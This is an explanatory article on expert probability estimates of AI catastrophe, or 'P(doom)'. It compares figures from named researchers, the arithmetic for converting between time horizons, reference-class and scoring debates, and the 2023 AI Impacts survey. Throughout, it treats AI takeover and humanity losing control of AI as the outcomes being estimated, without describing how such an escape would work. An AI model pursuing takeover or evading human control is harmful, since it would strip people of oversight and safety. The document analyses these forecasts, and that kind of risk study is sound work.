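# Expert Probability Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk

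## What experts are asked when they are asked for a probability of AI catastrophe

An expert probability estimate of catastrophic AI risk is a percentage that a researcher, forecaster or official gives for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a very large disaster, up to and including human extinction. Some estimates come from expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining judgements from people with relevant knowledge, and others come from interviews or social media posts. People informally call these numbers P(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they differ over what doom covers. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some mean literal extinction. Others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

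Public warnings about AI catastrophe came before public probability estimates. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability or date. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes it in his sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

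The percentages reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), agreed in a public post, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the post the next morning. CBS News put the figure in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans*", and Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views within days.

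Other insiders spoke up around the same time. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, appears in a report by the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) about a warning that humanity could face extinction within three years and that regulation is needed quickly. In early October, Geoffrey Irving (2026) wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that there was about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He had until recently been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

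Irving is not necessarily five times as worried as Hubinger, because they were answering different questions. Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years, while Irving set no time limit. The "two to 10 years" in Irving's essay is the period in which human decisions settle the outcome, and the deaths themselves could come later. One person could put the risk at 12% by 2036 and 50% eventually. Williams's warning differs from both because it has a three-year horizon and includes a demand for regulation that might change the outcome.

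### The four parts of the question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that expert pundits are often too vague to be held to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to tie each forecast to something measurable and set a deadline. A question about AI catastrophe has to specify a little more: the event, its size, the horizon (the date or number of years within which the event must happen to count) and the conditions assumed.

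The event itself is hard to define. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for everything from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. If terrorists kill millions with a virus that an AI model helped them design, experts will disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe or terrorism. The word "could" adds another ambiguity. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill all humans is, read literally, a claim about what AI will be able to do, though Hubinger presumably meant the chance that it happens. A RAND scientist writing in Scientific American describes a study of the narrower question, which asked only whether AI could exterminate humanity and set aside whether it would try.

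The meaning of a forecast depends on its conditions as much as on its dates. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an open letter that Nikola Jurkovic, of the AI testing organisation METR, wrote to his family in November 2026. Jurkovic wrote that, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" of the most advanced AI development, the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 is similar to that of a coin toss. His estimate does not cover the risk if there is a slowdown, and it cannot be tested if governments impose one.

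Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, gave two figures in one lecture that November. If developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can, Christiano expects "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Christiano also gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year people cannot go about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports both figures but then confuses them, applying the coin flip to "the next year or so" and omitting the condition about how developers build AI. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, took a different claim from the same lecture, that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in a room. That claim ranks causes of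 death, and since people die of many things, the top cause can account for far less than half of the deaths.

News reports also changed the claim in Hubinger's post. Axios quoted "the next decade" correctly but opened its report with "this decade", which ends in 2030. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, likewise wrote of extermination "within the decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added a condition, "without proper safeguards", which the quoted post does not contain. Two days after the posts, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied to Coxon's suggestion that humanity might be gone in five years, so a reader could accept his rebuttal in full and still agree with Hubinger.

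The table shows what several speakers were estimating, including Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer. Turner's estimate, given at a summit in October, comes from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Axios printed Hinton's figure without a time horizon, but Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) give a horizon of three decades in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*

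| Speaker | Event and size | Horizon | Stated condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | More than 10% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | 10 years | None | One in three |
| Hinton | AI leads to human extinction | 30 years | None | 10–20% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | None | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
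| Christiano | Death, enslavement or collateral damage ends normal life | 1 year | None | About 20% |
| Jurkovic | AI destroys or disempowers humanity | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | About 50% |

Three people here gave even odds, each for a different question. Only Hubinger and Turner estimated the same event over the same period, and their answers do not strictly contradict each other, because one in three is "more than 10%".

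### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Studies define a catastrophe as harm above a stated size, but that size varies so much that a probability of "catastrophe" is close to meaningless without it. Some studies require the death of 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. Others count a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses.

Extinction is the end of humanity, although some studies also count a fall in the population below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, which large numbers of people could survive. In a written statement in September, Christiano describes more than one of these harms, expecting that without more robust alignment "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and then "most people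 could die". Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe. The death of most people is a catastrophe by any of the definitions above, but it is not extinction.

Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. No such rule links catastrophe and existential catastrophe. A war or plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but humanity might recover from it. A permanent takeover by machines would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. An expert who fears the plague and an expert who fears the takeover may therefore both say 15% while agreeing on very little about the risk.

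Using an estimate of extinction risk as an estimate of broader catastrophe is therefore misleading, and so is the reverse. The RAND team in Scientific American considered only "a complete wipeout of our species" and excluded societal collapse, so proving a wipeout impossible would not have changed the chance of collapse. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. The calculation works because Gowers uses "x-risk", a term others use for every existential catastrophe, to mean only extinction by AI. It would not work with a probability of disempowerment, because disempowered people may still be alive.

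### What the percentage expresses

A probability of AI catastrophe expresses a degree of belief, because there are no earlier extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, as an engineer can do with valves that have failed. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of the event as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten while blindfolded. Whether such a belief deserves any weight without past cases is a separate dispute, and some of the people who give numbers are critical of them. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers one is "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports, and Irving says of the 50% that "I’m not claiming precision".

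Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear it as they would a 10% chance of an aeroplane crash. The laboratory reading is a fair description, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A passenger who has no crash records but, after careful thought, estimates a 10% chance of a crash has as good a reason not to fly as one who took the figure from a database.

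The usual test of such beliefs is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should occur. A single event cannot show whether 10% was right, and no one would survive an extinction to check the forecast. Smaller harms are easier to observe and may carry information about larger ones. Tetlock is involved in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters that range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that the AI forecasters give the death of roughly a billion people a probability of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

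When many people answer, a study usually reports the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5%, but the 90% answer pulls the mean up to 21.6%. Answers about AI risk are often skewed like this, so readers need to know whether a headline figure is a median or a mean.

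A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else is true. To get from there to an overall figure, one has to weigh each condition by its own likelihood:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if slowdown) × P(slowdown) + P(catastrophe if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown)

An expert might give a 50% chance of catastrophe without a slowdown and 10% with one, and think a slowdown 40% likely. The expert's overall probability is then 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 34%. A journalist could accurately quote this expert at 10%, 34% or 50%, provided the article said what the figure assumed about a slowdown.

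### Converting between horizons

The annual hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it *h* and suppose that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*, the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and the probability of the event within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

If we take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% in ten years and assume a constant annual probability *h*, then (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9, and *h* is about 1.05%. Over five years, the probability is 1 − 0.9^0.5, or 5.1%. From 2026 to 2100 (74 years), it is 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54%. Someone with this view could truthfully answer 1%, 5%, 10% or 54%, depending on the period the question covers.

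The same arithmetic shows how much a missing date can distort a comparison. Hinton's 10–20%, spread evenly over three decades, comes to only 3.5–7.2% for the first ten years. That is below Hubinger's 10%, though without dates Hinton's figure looks at least as high. Hubinger's 10% would fall to about 4.4% if "this decade" covered only the years through 2030.

A constant hazard is a poor model of AI, however. It suits dangers such as asteroid strikes, where the risk stays about the same from year to year. AI systems change from month to month, and the people who give these numbers mostly fear systems that do not exist yet. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, for example. The hazard might be near zero for five years, then climb, and later fall to zero if researchers learn to control the new systems. Hubinger's ten-year figure would then still be 10%, but the five-year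 figure would be close to zero and the figure for 2100 would be 10% instead of 54%. Jurkovic gives a 5–20% chance that catastrophe stops people celebrating the holidays at the end of 2027. A constant hazard that gave a 50% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 would give about 17% by the end of 2027. Most of Jurkovic's range is below 17%, which may reflect a rising hazard, although the two events are not worded alike.

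An expert's ten-year estimate cannot by itself yield an estimate for the century, because the risks in different decades may not be independent, so the expert has to give both. Suppose an expert thinks it 20% likely that humans cannot control advanced AI, in which case every decade brings a 50% risk of extinction, and 80% likely that they can, in which case there is no risk. The ten-year probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. By 2100 it has reached only about 20%, and it can never go higher, because most of the expert's doubt is about whether humans can control advanced AI, which is already settled one way or the other. Each decade without extinction would also be evidence that they can.

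The time horizon also determines which dangers count. A short horizon suits decisions that governments must make now, and people will live to see whether the forecast was right. But it excludes later dangers, so an expert who expects superintelligence in 2045 and thinks it will probably be fatal should still give a probability near zero for the next ten years, and will look like an optimist. A horizon of 2100 includes that danger, but it also covers technologies and governments that nobody can describe today. And the estimate doesn't show whether the danger is three years away or sixty, which is what a minister deciding on regulation most needs to know.

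Some researchers estimate the probability of each step required for a catastrophe instead of a single overall number. Others ask experts to rate risks such as cyberattacks or false information separately. One way to do this is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

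## Whether an event without precedent can be given a probability

Critics of P(doom) say that a percentage has no basis without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask readers to imagine a forecast that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years. Anyone who heard it would ask for evidence beyond the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign" for the same reason.

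Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than Shendruk's. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts. They object to governments relying on these forecasts, because they think that the existing estimates are extremely unreliable and that nobody can justify them.

### Past cases, models and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, such as those in the same city. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class, and they call the frequency of the event within it the base rate. Every event belongs to many reference classes, so choosing one always takes some intuition. The choice hardly matters for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different set of accident data might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions,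 the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not really a problem, and distinguishes between asking which class gives an event's one true probability and asking which class a forecaster should use. If a probability is a degree of belief, an event has no single true probability. But the forecaster still has to start from some class, and the choice can change the estimate enormously.

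A model of the process can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The forecasting models that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption holds, we can't infer from it whether people could control such an AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI safety text, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom).

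Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement needs past cases or a model as much as any other method does, and that giving a subjective probability only spares the forecaster from explaining it. But a forecaster who can't explain an estimate can still point to a good record on other questions. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on whether such a record is evidence of accuracy about an event without precedent.

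### A reference class built from past disasters

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt looked for past cases by compiling wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters from Wikipedia's lists. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly occurred about a tenth as often. The rate for events that kill 10% of humanity is therefore 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance over 25 years.

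Steinhardt then added 10 percentage points for AI because, he argued, it resembles several causes of past disasters: it can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and AI systems could learn to coordinate and seek power, as groups of humans do. He also noted, as a reason for optimism, that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe of this size.

The historical part of this estimate is sound for smaller catastrophes, where eleven events are enough for a rough rate, but it gets weaker as the death toll rises. At 0.2% a year, only about one event killing 10% of humanity would be expected since 1500, so that rate depends heavily on the fitted curve. The AI part makes up two-thirds of the 15% total and does not come from the historical data. Steinhardt promised to justify it in his next post, but no such post appears among those he published on the forum LessWrong, under the name jsteinhardt, up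 to March 2025.

The curve also fails if we extend it to extinction, which Steinhardt does not do. It would give an event that killed everyone a probability of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude from our species' survival for at least 200,000 years that the annual probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. At 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be practically zero. Even without wars, the curve would imply about 1 in 7,000, which is still too high, because famines and epidemics make up 12 of the 17 deadliest events in Steinhardt's full list. The curve must therefore bend somewhere between the death of 10% of humanity and the death of everyone, so we cannot obtain an extinction risk by scaling down a catastrophe risk. The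 1 in 14,000 figure does not limit the risk from AI either, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude dangers that our ancestors never faced.

Steinhardt's other reference class is the extinction of animals. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread across the world, compared with an expected 4%. If the arrival of a more capable species is the right comparison, AI might give us about a one in three chance of extinction. Spread evenly over those 40,000 years, however, 34% comes to about 0.01% per decade. *Things usually end slowly* argues more generally that past extinctions and collapses of civilisations usually took a very long time. AI might act much faster than prehistoric hunters, but the case for that depends on facts about AI, and the mammal extinctions are not evidence for it.

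Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compared many such classes and found that they put the probability of human extinction by superhuman AI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Known threats such as asteroids and engineered pandemics average about 0.005% over fifty years. Species that met a newly capable species average about 6.7%. Freitas-Groff also considered earlier inventions that seemed threatening, none of which wiped us out. With the prior that Freitas-Groff chose, *n* such inventions without an extinction leave a probability of

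0.5 / (*n* + 1)

for the next one. If we count 81 separate inventions, that is 0.6%. If we group the same inventions into seven kinds, it is about 6%. The history is identical, and the answer changes tenfold because of how we sort it.

Sceptics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. People who expect AI to treat humans as humans treated other animals should be much more worried than people who see it as one more frightening invention. That is useful, but a range whose top is more than 1,600 times its bottom can support either alarm or indifference. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction has no reference class, but it would be more accurate to say that it has too many and that nobody can show which is right.

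### Why a good record on common events proves little

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains two common scores that forecasting contests use to measure skill. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows both as penalties, so lower is better.

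| Forecast | Brier penalty, no event | Brier penalty, event | Log penalty, no event | Log penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier penalties differ by only 0.0001, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred. In an election, a forecaster who gives the winner 70% gets a penalty of 0.09, and one who gives the winner 60% gets 0.16, a difference 700 times as large. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate hundreds of rare dangers a hundredfold and offset the added penalties with one slightly better election forecast.

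If the event happens, the log score penalizes the lower forecast severely, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, while the Brier score is nearly the same for both forecasts. That supports a complaint in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) that current scoring penalizes people too little for ignoring rare disasters. Judging forecasters only on the disasters that occurred would be worse, because they could then do best by predicting calamity every time, as *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) explains.

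Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard exaggeration is to detect. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

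The trillion is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck swamp everything else. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. MacKay gives a formula for this comparison. Write ε for the 1% floor. The better forecaster's average advantage per question is then ε³/3, and the variance of the gap between their scores is about ε⁴/3. For 95% confidence, the number of questions needed is roughly

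1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000.

Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so about 800 well-chosen questions would be enough. A simpler test can detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events with fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because the chance of that result at a true 1% is about 5%.

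The big forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, used questions about events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, write that no one had tested how well the winning methods work for extreme risks. They expect the benefit of those methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, though they say nobody knows how quickly.

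Testing forecasters on 300 rare floods, coups and bank failures would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection. They argue that we would not believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced that aliens were coming, because skill at predicting elections does not carry over to predicting aliens. The same could be true of floods and AI. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a bigger problem than the arithmetic of scoring, and it affects both the forecaster and anyone who checks the forecaster's record.

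Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* gives them some support, citing research in which people tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. A weaker reason they give is that scoring rules encourage an uncertain forecaster to report the mean of the probabilities that seem possible, which a few high values can pull up. But the mean is the correct answer for a one-off event. For example, someone who thinks a bag is equally likely to hold one red ball in a hundred or one in a million should put the chance of drawing red at about 0.5%.

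### The case for giving a number anyway

Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers, while numbers let people compare their beliefs. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had thought the attack 80% likely, raises it only to 10.2%.

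The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of disaster after it, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original total. This slip in Hickman's example also supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "remote" before the attack and "unlikely" after it.

Hickman's other argument is about accountability. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February, so everyone could soon see how the forecasters had done. On AI risk, forecasters can be held accountable only for their forecasts of nearer developments, such as how quickly AI improves. The worrier's numbers could be badly wrong even though they are consistent with one another.

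Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by advising governments not to restrict AI development, because they think restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment under the essay, Aryeh Englander asks how they can be so confident of that if, as they argue, nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thinks the policies should also help if the risk is high. Their defence is that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify it, but that is a view about who bears the burden of proof and gives no reason to think the risk is low.

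Tetlock and colleagues argue that governments can't avoid probabilities even if they refuse to state them. They are responding to Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who want society to guard against ruinous risks and think forecasting tournaments are useless for that purpose. Taleb and his co-authors also admit that some alarms are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues reply that telling a frivolous alarm from a serious one requires at least a rough idea of how likely the disaster is.

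A simple calculation shows what a decision implies. Suppose a safety measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. On average, it is worth buying if

P(catastrophe) > *C* / *L*.

If a government cares only about average costs and believes a measure would work, declining to spend $1 billion on it to prevent a $1 trillion loss implies a probability below 0.1%. The decision gives only an upper limit on the implied probability and is not evidence that the government is right. The formula also breaks down if *L* has no limit, because any probability above zero then justifies any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the mathematics of expected loss does not determine what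 humanity's future is worth, so someone has to decide that separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. This avoids the need for a single number, but Hickman asks which range to use. A policy that works for anything from 0.001% to 1% may be reckless at 20%, and leaving 20% out of the range is also a probability judgement.

### Whether an accurate number would help

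Harford's objection would apply even to a perfect forecast. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframes, the room-sized computers that businesses used before personal computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but did not think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast may have been exactly right, but much of the demand went to laptops and game consoles. Harford says the planners should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. He doubts that swapping P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI.

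The best answer comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic like Covid-19 in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Presumably he would have bought masks and tests earlier, at a cost that might have looked wasteful at 1%. He could have used the number to decide whether to spend the money at all, though not what to buy. Similarly, a science-fiction writer could have described the laptop to the mainframe company, but the company would still have had to judge how likely that future was before giving up a profitable business.

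Harford is right about a P(doom) that nobody breaks down by cause. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop a terrorist from making a virus, but it does little about an AI system that escapes human control. A reader can't tell from a P(doom) of 10% which of these to worry about. The number is most useful for deciding how much effort the whole problem deserves.

### Objections to any number and to a precise one

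Some of these objections rule out a precise figure but not a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that an evaluator who is unsure about a 40% estimate give a range instead, such as 25–50%. The disagreement between reference classes is a good reason not to trust a single figure of 1%, but it is compatible with a range as wide as Freitas-Groff's, from 0.01% to 17%. The scoring problem concerns only small probabilities. It doesn't apply to Irving's 50%, which is well inside the range that tournaments have tested, and Hubinger's 10% is at the edge of that range.

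Other objections apply to a range as much as to a single figure. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasters have no useful evidence to draw on, both ends of a range are guesses too. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) similarly worries that Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, "breaks down when your categories are imperfect". A forecaster can add a category for dangers that nobody has thought of, but its probability will be another guess. Harford's objection also doesn't depend on precision, since the mainframe company's number may have been exactly right.

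The survival of our species and the fate of other mammals provide some useful evidence, however little, so it goes too far to claim there is none. This evidence supports a very wide range of probabilities, and a government that accepts such a range still has to choose which end to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) says that, for AI harms in general, a regulator can use the upper bound to err on the side of caution or the lower bound to avoid unnecessary rules.

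## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of the wording

Past disasters barely narrow the range of plausible probabilities, so pollsters have sought a narrower estimate by asking the people who build AI. Even a very good poll can only show what AI researchers believe, and they could all be wrong.

In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. Respondents gave an average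 of 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The four groups included in that average gave different estimates. People who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI put the probability of the worst outcome at 18% on average, and people from two conferences on human-level AI put it at 24%. The average was 6% among members of the Greek AI association and 8% among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The more worried groups also replied at higher rates, perhaps because Müller and Bostrom had organised conferences that they attended. The response rate was 65% for the human-level AI conferences and 10% for the Greek association. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, and the extra replies had resembled those received, the overall average would have been about 12%.

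AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began a series of surveys in 2016 that asked authors at leading AI conferences to assign probabilities to the same five outcomes. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A different team asked similar authors the same question in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 who replied. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, and most claims about what "AI experts" think about extinction risk come from it.

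Nearly every respondent estimated the probability of an extinction-level outcome twice. The first time, they assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among the five outcomes. Near the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three direct questions at random. About half estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter estimated the probability that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI. The remaining quarter estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause such an outcome within 100 years.

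| Question | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines outdo humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

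The three direct questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction, but according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Adding a time limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, although the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance in groups of this size. Perhaps most researchers think that if AI is going to destroy us, it will do so within a century. That would fit their other forecasts, in which they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Or perhaps they paid little attention to the date. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody answered both versions. A ten-year limit would be a better test, since anyone who took it seriously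 should give a much lower number.

The survey's 5% comes to about 0.5% per decade if spread evenly over the century. Hubinger's 10% for the next ten years is about twenty times that, so quoting the survey in support of Hubinger misleadingly treats the two estimates as similar.

The median answer to the question about control was 10%, twice the 5% median for the general question, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and so can't be more likely than the total. One possible reason is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, but the doubling also overstates the difference between the two sets of answers. People like round numbers, and few of them choose anything between 5% and 10%. The share who answered 10% or more was 47% on the general question and 51% on the control question, which was enough to move the median from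 5% to 10%. Chance alone could produce that four-point difference.

The format of the answer seems to have mattered more. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave the worst one 9% on average. A random half of the same people also answered the direct general question, and their average was 16.2%. The five-outcome question assumed that superhuman machines exist, which should, if anything, have made its figure higher. The other four outcomes probably reminded people of what else could happen and took up some of their 100%. Some respondents may also believe that humanity could lose its power without the result being extremely bad.

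### Why the mean is three times the median

The 1,321 answers to the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their answers averaged at least 27%. At least one respondent in twenty answered 70% or more, and those people alone account for more than a fifth of the mean.

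The gap therefore shows that there is no typical opinion for either average to represent. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the estimates run from 0% to 70%. Many researchers consider the risk negligible, many consider it alarming, and the median answer is 5%. Saying "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" suggests that they have examined the problem and roughly agree. If a government wants only one average, which one it should use depends on rules for combining answers, and those rules have their own difficulties.

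Overall, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

### Who replied

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey, so its median could be misleading if worried researchers were much more likely to take part. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 0%, the true median among AI researchers would be 0%. Nobody thinks that happened, but the replies alone can't rule it out. Scientific American's article suggests the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

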